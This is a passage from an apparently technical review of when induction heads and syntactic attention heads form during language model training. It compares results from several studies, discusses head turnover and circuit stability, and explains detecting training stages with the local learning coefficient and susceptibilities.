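Chen and colleagues equate 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens in the caption of the main results table in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. At 131,072 tokens per step, the correct figure is 13 billion. The misprint is still in the latest version of the paper, from March 2025. A reader who used the caption to convert steps to tokens would place the transition at about 3 million tokens, a thousand times too early.

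Even the correct conversion from steps to tokens assumes that every sequence is full. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues put the first 10,000 steps at 133 million tokens, about a tenth of the 1.3 billion that full sequences would contain. Each of their sequences holds one pair of sentences. Their corpus has 109 million pairs and 5.7 billion tokens, or 52 tokens per pair, so about 90 percent of the 512 positions are empty.

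Their models therefore saw far fewer tokens per step than the nominal batch size suggests, yet matched the official MultiBERTs at step 20,000. If the official sequences were mostly full, the number of updates matters more for this kind of learning than the number of tokens. The induction results also suggest this, since induction heads form after fewer tokens when batches are small.

### Would better settings remove the break?

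Chen and colleagues concede that the abrupt change might disappear with the right architecture and optimizer settings. They cite work suggesting that such transitions may come mainly from poorly chosen settings that make training unstable. Their own runs give some reason for concern, because training became numerically unstable for some seeds after 300,000 steps. They had planned to train for a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000.

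MultiBERTs, the obvious comparison, trained for two million steps and ended up slightly better. Its transition came earlier, so settings or software can evidently move the date. It is harder to tell whether they can also smooth out the break. The probe scores of the retrained models rose over about 9,000 steps, which is fast compared with a full run but not a sudden jump. The probe doesn't directly measure the heads, so UAS could still have jumped within that stretch.

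The break also appears in GPT-style models, which have a different architecture, training objective and corpus. This is better evidence that it isn't specific to one training recipe. The direct test would be to vary the learning rate or warm-up of a BERT model and see whether the break goes away, but none of these studies did that.

### The same measure in GPT-style models

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) had to adapt UAS because a GPT-style model attends only to earlier words. Each pair of words therefore has one attention weight, from the later word to the earlier one. A word near the start of a text also spreads its attention over far fewer words than one near the end, so the weights aren't on the same scale. Aoyama and Wilcox rescaled them and got similar results.

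Aoyama and Wilcox also replaced the break formula with a threshold, as they did for induction heads, to make the date less sensitive to small fluctuations. They don't report the threshold they used. In the invented series above, a threshold of 40 percent gives step 25,000, later than either result from the formula.

In Pythia, the jump in UAS at about 512 million tokens corresponds to step 256. The previous official checkpoint is step 128, so the jump happened between about 0.27 and 0.54 billion tokens. That is well before the induction interval of 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens, so by this method syntactic heads came first. In two-layer GPT-2 models with four sequences per batch, both transitions fall between 32 and 64 million tokens, and the checkpoints can't show which came first.

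| Models | What marks the transition | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, Chen and colleagues | Steep loss drop, with the UAS spike at its start | 20,000 to 30,000 | 2.6 to 3.9 billion |
| MultiBERTs, official | UAS already at its plateau | 0 to 20,000 | Up to 2.6 billion |
| MultiBERTs, retrained by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | Steep rise in probe scores | 1,000 to 10,000 | 13 to 133 million |
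| Pythia 70M, 160M, 410M, Aoyama and Wilcox | UAS passes a threshold | 128 to 256 | 0.27 to 0.54 billion |
| Two-layer GPT-2, Aoyama and Wilcox | UAS passes a threshold | 7,800 to 15,600 | 32 to 64 million |

The transition date differs between models whether we count steps or tokens. If we count predictions instead, two of the rows roughly agree. Chen and colleagues hid 15 percent of tokens, so their models had made roughly 0.4 to 0.6 billion predictions by the loss drop, which is close to the Pythia interval. But the small GPT-2 models went through the transition after only a tenth as many predictions, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

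### Human reading times as an outside check

Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how well language models predict human reading. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is less predictable. Researchers fit a regression that predicts reading times from word length and frequency, then add the language model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word. The improvement in fit measures how closely the model's predictions match human readers' expectations. Oh and Schuler had earlier found that, in Pythia models of every size, this match was best after about 2 billion training tokens and then got worse, even as the models became better at predicting text.

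The peak in fit to reading data does not always come at 2 billion tokens. When Aoyama and Wilcox trained GPT-2 models with several batch sizes, the syntactic transition and the peak both shifted, but they stayed close together across about three orders of magnitude in tokens. This held for three of the four sets of reading data but not for MECO, an eye-tracking corpus with known errors such as misaligned and repeated words.

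The match supports the dates, since human reading data have no connection to attention heads, but it can't show which kind of head matters. The syntactic and induction dates differ by a factor of about four in Pythia and fall in the same interval in small GPT-2 models, so they are hard to separate on a scale that covers a factor of a thousand. A model with no attention layers never got worse at predicting reading times, but a one-layer model did. Since one-layer models don't normally form induction heads, these results suggest that induction heads don't fully explain the decline.

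To find out whether particular heads cause the decline, Aoyama and Wilcox ablated heads one at a time in five models, at five checkpoints each. They then tested whether removing a more syntactic or more induction-like head improved the fit more. More than half of the 200 resulting correlations were not significant, and they report that none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The signs in GPT-2 were also generally the reverse of those in Pythia. They conclude that specific heads don't explain the decline.

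That last statement doesn't fit the paper's own example. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, a head's prefix-matching score had a correlation of 0.7 with the improvement in fit from removing that head, across 48 heads on Dundee, another eye-tracking corpus. By the standard formula, a correlation that strong would arise by chance less than one time in a million, so it easily remains significant after correcting for 200 tests. Induction heads may therefore hurt the fit on that corpus at that stage, although the results on the other corpora are too inconsistent to support a general rule.

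They then tried to prevent the transition in two-layer GPT-2 models. One set of models had the penalty on syntactic attention, and another had a penalty on copying. For the copying penalty, they fed the model repeated random sequences and penalized attention to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. This penalty kept prefix-matching scores near zero and lowered the in-context learning score.

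Models trained with the syntactic penalty usually ended training with a better fit to reading times than ordinary models. On Natural Stories, a corpus of self-paced reading, the ordinary model's fit declined after the transition, while the most strongly penalized model's fit kept improving. The copying penalty gave mixed results and made the fit worse on MECO at both strengths. In many cases the penalties only reduced the decline. The syntactic heads, or something else that the syntactic penalty suppresses along with them, therefore seem to be only part of the cause of the decline.

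### Why UAS doesn't predict which finished model is better

Chen and colleagues found no correlation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or the loss across all 25 finished MultiBERTs models. If syntactic heads matter for grammar, one might expect models with higher UAS to do better on BLiMP.

The reported R² values, −2,821 for the loss and −317 for BLiMP, can't be squared correlations, which lie between 0 and 1. R² can be negative when it compares predictions with actual values, because the predictions can be worse than guessing the average. For example, if the models' BLiMP scores vary by about 1 point and the predictions are off by 18, R² is 1 − 18² = −323. The team may have used UAS directly as a prediction of the other score, without first fitting a line. If so, the R² values don't measure correlation, and the evidence is the scatter plots, which show no visible trend.

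The sample is also small. With 25 models, a correlation has to be about 0.4 or stronger to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so a moderate one could go undetected.

Even a true correlation of zero between UAS and BLiMP accuracy wouldn't contradict the suppression experiments, because all 25 finished models have syntactic heads, while those experiments compared models that had them with models that had hardly any. Suppose BLiMP accuracy is 62 percent without syntactic heads, rises as UAS goes from 20 to 40 percent, and stays at 75 percent at any higher UAS. If the finished models all have a UAS between 45 and 55 percent, UAS and BLiMP accuracy will be unrelated among them, even though each needed the heads to reach 75 percent. Chen and colleagues' experiment rewarding syntactic attention is consistent with this, since it raised UAS but not BLiMP accuracy at step 100,000.

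If the heads matter early and lose their importance later, as Timkey and Linzen suggest for GPT-2, UAS in the finished model measures only what remains of them, which may be unrelated to how well the model learned grammar.

Aoyama and Wilcox conclude from the missing correlation that the strength of syntactic attention doesn't explain a model's eventual grammatical ability. That is fair, but timing is a better test of whether the syntactic attention heads drive learning. If they do, runs in which the heads form earlier should also improve earlier on BLiMP. The five retrained MultiBERTs runs have enough early checkpoints for a first test of this, though a test on five runs could detect only a very strong relationship.

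## Does the mechanism that forms at the transition survive to the end of training?

The copying ability that appears at the induction transition lasts to the end of training, but many of the heads that first provide it stop doing so. In the three models that Xu compared, the strong induction heads at formation and those in the finished model overlapped by only about a third. The date of the transition therefore may not be when a particular induction head in the finished model formed.

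### Dating backward and dating forward

Backward tracing finds induction heads in the finished model and follows them back through the checkpoints, so it dates only the heads that survive to the end of training. Forward screening tests every head at every checkpoint and records when any head first shows the induction pattern, even if different heads provide it later.

The two methods give different results for Pythia 1B. L7H0 (layer 7, head 0, counting from zero) is one of the model's three strong induction heads at the end of training. At 6 billion tokens, its selectivity was still below Xu's threshold of 50, but L4H4 and L5H7 had already reached 172 and 164. Someone who traced only L7H0 would conclude that induction heads formed after 6 billion tokens.

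The usual measures, the best prefix-matching score and UAS, use whichever heads score best at each checkpoint, so they can stay level even if the best heads are different ones.

### How many heads stay

Xu measured overlap using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The head counts below follow from Xu's overlaps, lists of final heads and ablation groups.

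| Model | First sampled checkpoint with a strong head (tokens) | Strong heads then | Lost by the end | Gained by the end | Final heads | Overlap | Last final head appears (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 80 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion or earlier | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1,677 billion |

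The overlaps are similar, but OLMo kept its first strong head and gained others, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost heads. OLMoE's two strongest heads at its first public checkpoint, L7H15 and L6H1, fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while its L9H8 rose from 25 to 165. Pythia's L5H7 declined less, to about the threshold. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

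Xu also reports that two-thirds of the final heads had appeared within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training. This is compatible with an overlap of one-third because some early heads do not last. At 6 billion tokens, Pythia 1B had five strong heads, but only two of them were among its three final heads.

The figures for OLMo are inconsistent. An overlap of 0.33 with no heads lost means that one of the three final heads was present at 10 billion tokens, but Xu's table of final heads shows two by then. Xu also reports three strong heads at 23 billion tokens. If none dropped out, these must be the final three, yet the table shows the last one appearing only at the end of training, after 130 times as many tokens. That head, L12H8, finished with a selectivity of 56, so it may have crossed the threshold more than once.

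When this head formed hardly matters for the function. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion paper on the method, Xu (2026) ablated only OLMo's other two heads, and accuracy on random-token induction fell from 1 percent to 0.05 percent. Removing more heads made no further difference. However, the test used 2,000 sequences, so this is a fall from 20 correct answers to one.

The comparison could also understate the turnover. Pythia 1B already had a strong head at 2.1 billion tokens, a checkpoint that Xu's main comparison skips. Any head that formed by then and faded before 6 billion tokens would be missing from the count, as would any OLMoE head that formed and faded before 20 billion tokens.

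The selectivity that Pythia 1B's heads reach by chance stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 at the five checkpoints where Xu measured it, so a threshold of 50 is strict throughout training. A larger change in this noise level could have made heads seem to appear and disappear.

### Do the lost heads still matter?

A head that stops showing the induction pattern may still contribute to induction in another way. Xu tested this by setting groups of heads to zero and measuring how often the model correctly completed a pair of random tokens it had seen once. The finished models get only about 4 to 5 percent of these right.

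| Model | Heads removed | Change at formation (points) | Change in the finished model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Lost heads, all now attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B | Final induction heads | | −3.8 |
| OLMoE | Lost heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE | L6H1 alone, now a duplicate-token head | | −3.1 |
| OLMoE | L10H2 alone, now an attention sink | | −0.3 |
| OLMoE | Heads gained later | −1.7 | −4.3 |
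| OLMoE | L3H15, a duplicate-token head throughout | | −3.2 |

Some heads that lost the copying pattern became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the content. These heads no longer mattered for induction. L6H1 became a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token rather than to the token after it, and it still mattered. Removing L3H15, which had never been an induction head, did about as much damage as removing L6H1. Xu concludes that finding the earlier copy is itself a step in induction, so a head can lose the copying pattern and keep a role in the circuit.

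This resembles the alternative wiring that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, where an earlier head locates previous copies of the current token for the induction head. The table also suggests that OLMoE's heads work in sequence. Removing the lost heads reduced the total of 4.8 points by 4.0, and removing the newer ones reduced it by 4.3, so the model needs each group for most of what it can do on this test.

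Xu attributes the difference between Pythia and OLMoE to what the lost heads became, not to architecture, because both outcomes occur within OLMoE. But of the three models, only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, and Xu had one training run per model.

A 10.2-point drop in accuracy requires a starting accuracy of at least 10.2 percent. Pythia 1B scored about 4 percent on this test at the end of training, so it was at least two and a half times as accurate at formation. By this measure, the induction capability weakened considerably, although Xu describes it as stable during training.

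The low accuracy also makes the ablations noisy. When Xu removed eight random sets of heads from Pythia 1B's induction layers, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 28.3 percent, compared with 4.05 percent for the intact model. Removing a ninth set raised it to 36 percent, and Xu found no explanation. Those sets were larger than the groups in the table, and Xu compared each group with four to eight random controls. Removing Pythia's final heads stands out, with accuracy 2.9 standard deviations below the controls. Removing its lost heads left accuracy one standard deviation above the controls, which doesn't rule out a small remaining role for them.

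From the appearance of the first strong induction head to the end of training, the number of attention sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head that became a sink stopped being one.

Other early induction heads turned into function vector heads, which Yin and Steinhardt saw emerge in Pythia models from about step 16,000. Xu's categories don't include function vectors, and Xu tested heads only on random tokens, so a head Xu counts as a sink could still help with few-shot prompts.

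### Stable algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four tasks in Pythia models:

- **Indirect objects:** choosing Mary, not John, as the recipient in the Mary-and-John sentences.
- **Greater-than:** continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Gendered pronouns:** continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".
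- **Subject-verb agreement:** continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".

They measured accuracy in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. To find a circuit, they scored every connection between components by how much it affected the answer. They then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

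Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens. Above a certain size, larger models learned no faster, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned the indirect-object task more slowly than the middle-sized ones. The heads involved appeared at similar times too. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, at about the same time as successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". Name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens (Pythia steps 1,000 to 4,000).

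Individual heads did not keep the same roles. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its function late in training, just as L11H0 gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level.

Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the model still solved the indirect-object task in the same way. In the finished Pythia-160M, they found three steps:

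1. Induction heads detect which name occurs twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. Name movers copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

For each step, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from the altered prompt and let the change reach the answer only through the next step. They divided the effect by the effect of doing the same to all heads that could influence that step. This ratio was above 70 percent for the last step and generally above 50 percent for the others. It stayed steady from when the circuit formed to the end of training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

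The team classified the heads again at each checkpoint, so the score measures the algorithm and doesn't change if one name mover replaces another. But at a score of 50 percent, heads of no known type account for the other half of the effect, and those heads could change a lot without changing the score. The team ran this test on only one of the four tasks, and they caution that harder tasks may allow several different algorithms.

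### Do the two studies conflict?

Xu and Tigges et al. agree that heads join and leave the circuit. Xu compares the heads in the circuit, while the main claim of Tigges et al. is about the steps those heads carry out. Tigges et al.'s score would not detect the change Xu saw in L6H1, because it counts induction heads and duplicate-token heads together, and L6H1 moved from one type to the other.

Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had more stable circuits, whereas Xu found that two-thirds of the combined heads differed at the 1B scale. These results seem to conflict, but the main stability measure used by Tigges and colleagues compares each circuit mostly with those at recent checkpoints, while Xu compares the beginning with the end. Suppose a circuit has ten heads and replaces one between each pair of checkpoints. Neighbouring circuits share nine of eleven heads, an overlap of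 0.82. After five replacements, the circuit shares five of fifteen heads with the original, an overlap of 0.33. Tigges and colleagues also compared each circuit with the final one, and the similarity rose unevenly over training, which fits Xu's result.

We can therefore be confident that strong induction heads formed in Pythia 1B between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, but we can't say that L4H4, L7H0 and L7H1 all formed then. A list of heads and the causal evidence for it both need to be tied to specific checkpoints. To show that a head performed the function at the transition, researchers have to ablate it at a checkpoint near the transition, as Xu did for the early heads that later faded.

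Even the final list of heads depends on the selectivity threshold. In Pythia 1B, three heads have a selectivity of at least 50, six have at least 30, and eleven have at least 10. Removing the top three lowers accuracy from 4.05 to 0.25 percent, and removing all eleven lowers it to zero.

### Other models and other runs

Turnover also occurs in a larger model and on a different kind of task. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed the components that OLMo-7B uses to recall facts such as Canada's capital, at 40 checkpoints and in the finished model. The number of heads involved grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The heads that contributed only to particular answers changed most, and at the last of the 40 checkpoints their overlap with the finished model was 0.2. That checkpoint comes less than a third of the way through training, at 838 billion of 2,731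 billion tokens, although the paper describes it as the one just before the final model. The team traced contributions without ablating anything, so some of the heads that changed may not have mattered.

The way a model is built can make early heads last. Kapl and colleagues studied a model that grew by duplicating its layers, and they reselected the top 2 percent of heads at each checkpoint. Prefix matching dropped after each early duplication but recovered quickly. Most of the strongest induction heads at the end of training were further-trained copies of two early heads, L2H9 and L2H10. Backward tracing would work well in that model if it followed the copies back to their originals.

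The same heads can also remain induction heads for a while in an ordinary model. Xu examined a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model after its main training and again after about 0.5 billion more tokens from a different web corpus. The same five induction heads passed the threshold both times. But the extra training was short compared with the 10 billion tokens before it, and far shorter than the period over which Pythia 1B's heads changed.

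Even with the same training recipe, a function can form in different heads. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories with six random seeds, planting a task in which the model had to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. All six runs learned the task, each with a different set of heads. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84 to 15 percent. Removing the heads identified in a second run, all in the last two layers, left the first model's accuracy at 84 percent. Nobody has repeated the comparison at the 1B scale, and the task was planted rather than naturally occurring. But if natural induction heads vary in the same way, a densely checkpointed rerun of a Pythia model can help date the function but can't show which heads first carried it in the original.

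## Can detectors find the induction transition in small models trained on real text?

The dates so far all come from researchers who knew which kind of head to look for, but a detector has to flag a transition without that knowledge. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector on a two-layer model trained on real text, and one of the detector's boundaries falls where the induction heads start to form. However, the direct comparison with head scores covers only one training run, and most of the other changes that this method and its successors flag have no verified mechanism to check them against.

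### What the local learning coefficient measures

The detector tracks the local learning coefficient (LLC) across checkpoints. Some small changes to a model's trained parameters raise the loss, while others barely affect it. The more changes there are that barely affect the loss, the more degenerate the loss landscape is around those parameters, and the lower the LLC.

To define it, take the parameters w* at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks,

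V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number that is 1 in simple cases. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. The LLC is then the number of bits of extra precision it takes to get twice as close to the minimum loss.

Consider a model with two parameters, a and b, and its minimum at zero:

- If the loss is a² + b², then λ = ½ + ½ = 1.
- If the loss is a² + b⁴, the landscape is flatter along b, and λ = ½ + ¼ = ¾.
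- If the loss is a², the model doesn't use b at all, and λ = ½.

The LLC therefore behaves like half the number of parameters in use, with those that barely affect the loss counting for less. Both a² and 100a² contribute ½, even though the second is much steeper. Measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, mostly measure steepness.

### Estimating it at a checkpoint

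Nobody can measure this volume directly in a model with millions of parameters. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator that samples parameter settings near the checkpoint and compares their loss with the checkpoint's own:

estimated λ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at the checkpoint).

Here n is the number of data samples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. In a degenerate landscape, the sampler easily finds other settings with low loss, so the gap is small and the estimate is low.

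The sampling works like noisy training on a leash:

1. Start at the checkpoint's parameters w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch and take a small step downhill.
3. Pull the parameters slightly back towards w* and add random noise.
4. Record the loss, and repeat from step 2.
5. Average the recorded losses over all steps and over several independent chains.

Steps 2 and 3 together make up the update

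w ← w − (δ/2) · [nβ · ∇loss(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

where δ is the step size and γ is the strength of the pull. For their two-layer model, the team ran 20 chains of 200 steps with batches of 100 sequences, and set nβ to 100 / ln 100, or about 21.7. If a checkpoint had a loss of 3 and the sampled settings averaged 5, the estimate would be 21.7 × 2, or about 43. Each checkpoint got the same sequence of batches and noise, so that luck in the sampling would not show up as a difference between checkpoints. The estimates for this one model took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about 6 to train it.

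The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one, so the sampler could move to parameters with lower loss. A strong pull towards w* prevents this. The team got stable estimates throughout training, but they describe the theoretical explanation as an open problem.

The estimator's accuracy is also hard to check in a language model, where the true value is unknown. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested it on toy models where theory gives the true value. For linear networks of limited rank, the estimates followed the predicted curve, with coefficients about 13 or 14 percent too low. For polynomial regression, they were also below the theoretical value, which Lakkapragada attributes to the narrow range of inputs. An error that changes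 during training would harm a detector, but a constant percentage error would do little harm because it wouldn't move the points where the curve flattens.

### From a curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues chose a model in which induction heads were known to form, with two layers of eight heads, no MLP layers and about 3.4 million parameters. They trained it on a filtered subset of the Pile for 50,000 steps of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens in total, and cut the vocabulary to 5,000 tokens to keep the model small. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and mostly analysed every tenth checkpoint, which makes this one of the most densely recorded runs on real text.

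The detector places a boundary wherever the LLC curve is briefly flat, and calls the stretch between two boundaries a stage. The idea comes from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that supplies the LLC. In Bayesian inference, the preferred region of parameter space is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ · ln n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 1.0 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.9 and an LLC of 50. Bayesian inference favors the first, simpler solution when data are scarce. At about 3,200 samples, the second solution's reduction in loss (0.1 × 3,200 = 320) roughly equals its added complexity penalty (40 × ln 3,200 ≈ 323), and beyond that point the second is favored. If training moves through such solutions in turn, the LLC should be level while the model stays near one and change as it moves to the next. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference,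 though, so the team presents this as motivation for the rule, not a proof.

They smoothed the LLC curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of the step number, and looked for points where the slope was zero. The slope may not reach zero where the curve flattens without reversing direction, so they also accepted points where it was at its smallest and below a set tolerance. They acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether time is on a logarithmic scale. Once these are fixed, the procedure sets the boundaries without further human judgment.

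Unlike the break formula of Chen and colleagues, this rule can return any number of boundaries, each marking the start or end of a change rather than its sharpest bend.

### The five stages

The rule gave four boundaries and therefore five stages. The token counts below follow from 102,400 tokens per step.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | Up to 0.09 billion | The model learned bigrams, that is, which token tends to follow which |
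| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | 0.09 to 0.67 billion | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | 0.67 to 0.87 billion | Previous-token heads developed |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | 0.87 to 1.74 billion | Induction heads formed, and the in-context learning score improved |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 1.74 to 5.1 billion | Nothing significant found |

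Two results support the first boundary. The model's predictions matched the actual frequencies of token pairs best at about step 900, within 0.3 of the lowest possible cross-entropy. Removing the model's information about token positions made almost no difference before that step but hurt predictions after it.

The LLC fell during stage 3, which is surprising because a useful component develops in that stage and the Bayesian account above describes switches to more complex solutions. Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory of neural network development explains the decreases. They suggest that heads starting to interact may be part of the reason.

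### Do the boundaries match the head scores?

The boundary at step 8,500 matches the mechanism well. Prefix-matching scores rose during stage 4 in the two second-layer heads that became induction heads, and the in-context learning score improved over the same stage. Stage 3 matches the mechanism less closely. Attention to the previous token had already risen slightly in some first-layer heads during stage 2, and the scores of the two previous-token heads kept rising through stage 4. The heads that later formed the circuit also began to read from one another's output in stage 2, before their attention patterns visibly changed.

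The team compared the curves by eye and did not apply a dating rule to the head scores, so there is no figure for how many steps separate the two dates. Stage 4 is also long, with the number of tokens seen doubling during it. That is about the same relative precision as the official Pythia checkpoints give for the induction transition in the Pythia models.

The learning rate was constant throughout training, so a warm-up schedule can't explain when the transition happened, though it might have in the small models of Olsson and colleagues. For 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula of Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider predicts that prefix matching starts to climb after about 1,400 steps, which is about a sixth of the observed number. The formula's prediction was also too early for the small models of Olsson and colleagues. The very small vocabulary or the missing MLP layers could contribute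 to the discrepancy here, but neither has been tested as a cause.

Hoogland and colleagues describe their prefix-matching score as attention from the second A back to the first A, which would pick out duplicate-token heads rather than induction heads. This is probably an error in the text, because Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, confirmed the same two heads by another method. They ablated each head, found the tokens whose predictions worsened most, and checked where the head had been attending. These two heads had mostly attended to the B in repeated pairs.

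### Which came first, the boundaries or the names?

Hoogland and colleagues computed the boundaries from the LLC alone, so the head scores could not have influenced where they fell. They then searched for changes in behaviour and structure that happened at the same time.

It leaves a lot of freedom in naming the stages. They cover all of training, so every change in the model falls in one of them, and anyone who measures enough things will find something to put in each. A match counts as evidence only if the change begins or ends close to a boundary, as the bigram and induction changes do. The induction stage is also the least affected by this problem, because earlier work on two-layer models had already shown that such a transition should happen.

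Stages 1 to 4 appeared in all five models trained with different seeds, which gives some further support. That comparison covers the loss and the LLC, not the head scores, so it shows that the boundaries are reproducible but not that they coincide with induction heads each time.

The one-layer model they trained could have been a good negative control, since it can't form ordinary induction heads, but their discussion of it concentrates on early training. Like the two-layer model, it best matched bigram frequencies at step 900, although this was its second boundary. Its LLC had already started to fall at about step 400, and they didn't investigate why.

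### One head at a time

The LLC of a whole model shows when a transition happens but not where in the model. Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore restricted it to single attention heads in the same two-layer model. To estimate this refined LLC, the sampler changes only one head's weights and keeps the rest of the model fixed. Researchers can also compute the loss on only one kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much of the head's complexity is used for that kind of text.

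They computed a curve for every head across training and grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm. The groups matched the team's separate classification of heads by what they do: previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads, and heads that memorize common token sequences. The memorizing heads had the highest refined LLC, which makes sense because a long list of memorized phrases takes more information to specify than a copying rule.

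The most important result for dating the transition concerns the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (layer 1, heads 6 and 7, counting from zero). Their refined LLCs on general text were almost equal at the end of training, but on code, the curve for 1:6 bent and peaked several thousand steps later than the curve for 1:7. To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated one head at a time at each checkpoint and measured the remaining in-context learning score, which shows the other head's contribution. With 1:7 ablated, the score improved when 1:6's curve peaked, and with 1:6 ablated, it improved when 1:7's curve peaked.

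This is the best agreement between an LLC-based signal and an independent date in any of these studies, because the independent date comes from an intervention. But the detection wasn't blind. The team chose code because its repeated names and syntax make induction useful, so their choice of data had already directed the method toward induction.

The controls are unusually thorough, and not all of them favour the LLC:

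- **Hessian trace.** This measure of total curvature, which is easier to tune, also detected the boundary between stages 3 and 4, where the induction heads start to form. It found the boundary between stages 1 and 2 as well, but couldn't separate stages 2 and 3.
- **Fisher information.** It gave a similar but noisier picture than the Hessian trace.
- **Hessian rank.** The team couldn't estimate it reliably and calls the results inconclusive.
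- **Ablation scores.** Measuring how much the loss rises when a head is removed clearly picked out 1:7 in stage 4 but was less clear about 1:6.

The Hessian trace would have been enough to find the start of the induction transition in this model. The LLC curve is cleaner and shows more of the other boundaries. In the separate experiment by Hoogland and colleagues on synthetic regression problems, Hessian measures showed only one of the four boundaries that appeared in the LLC.

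When Wang and colleagues recomputed the whole-model LLC on other kinds of text, the fall that defines stage 3 shifted from steps 6,500–8,500 to 5,500–8,000 for several datasets. They think a slight change in the sampling settings is a more likely cause than the text. A boundary can therefore be off by 500 to 1,000 steps, or up to about 0.1 billion tokens, for reasons unrelated to the model. Wang and colleagues also say they trust the ordering of LLC estimates more than the values.

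The refined LLC also led the team to an unexpected finding. The first-layer heads that memorize sequences appeared to lose information about simple sequences from stage 3 onward. The team guessed that these heads were starting to support second-layer heads with harder patterns, such as nested brackets. To test this, they disrupted only the signal from the first-layer heads to the bracket-matching head 1:5. This began to hurt predictions of nested closing brackets at about the time the curves had suggested. A useful detector needs to work in this order, with its signal coming before the causal test.

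### Susceptibilities

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, returned to the same model with a finer signal. A susceptibility measures how one head relates to one prediction. As with the LLC, a sampler visits parameter settings near a checkpoint. The team then asks whether changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on a particular next token:

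susceptibility = −covariance(overall loss increase from changing this head, loss on this token − overall loss).

If damaging the head tends to worsen the prediction of "leys" after "D" and "urs" more than it worsens predictions in general, the susceptibility is negative, and the team says the head *expresses* that continuation. If damaging the head makes the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head *suppresses* it. Each token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities, one per head.

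The team computed these numbers for 260,000 tokens in 13 kinds of text and mapped them at four checkpoints with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar points close together. At step 9,000, tokens that complete a repeated pair were mixed in with everything else. By step 17,500 they had separated along one side of the map, which had become visibly thicker. Between these two checkpoints, the share of these tokens' variance along the second-strongest direction in the data rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent.

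They compared this with earlier dates for the same model, and the agreement is good. Average susceptibilities for repeated pairs began rising slowly at around step 2,000 and rapidly sometime before step 10,000. The connection between previous-token heads and induction heads also strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, with a clear change of pace at about step 8,500. But most of the change in head scores came after step 8,500. So the early, slow phase of circuit formation appears in two measures that don't depend on where the heads attend.

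This has weaknesses as a test of detection. The team chose the four checkpoints to match the LLC stages, and one of the eight categories they used to colour the map was for repeated pairs. Someone without that category would have seen the map thicken but wouldn't have known why. The strongest control is repetition with other seeds. Three further models showed a similar layout even though their induction heads differed. One had a single induction head, 1:0, and another had two, 1:1 and 1:3.

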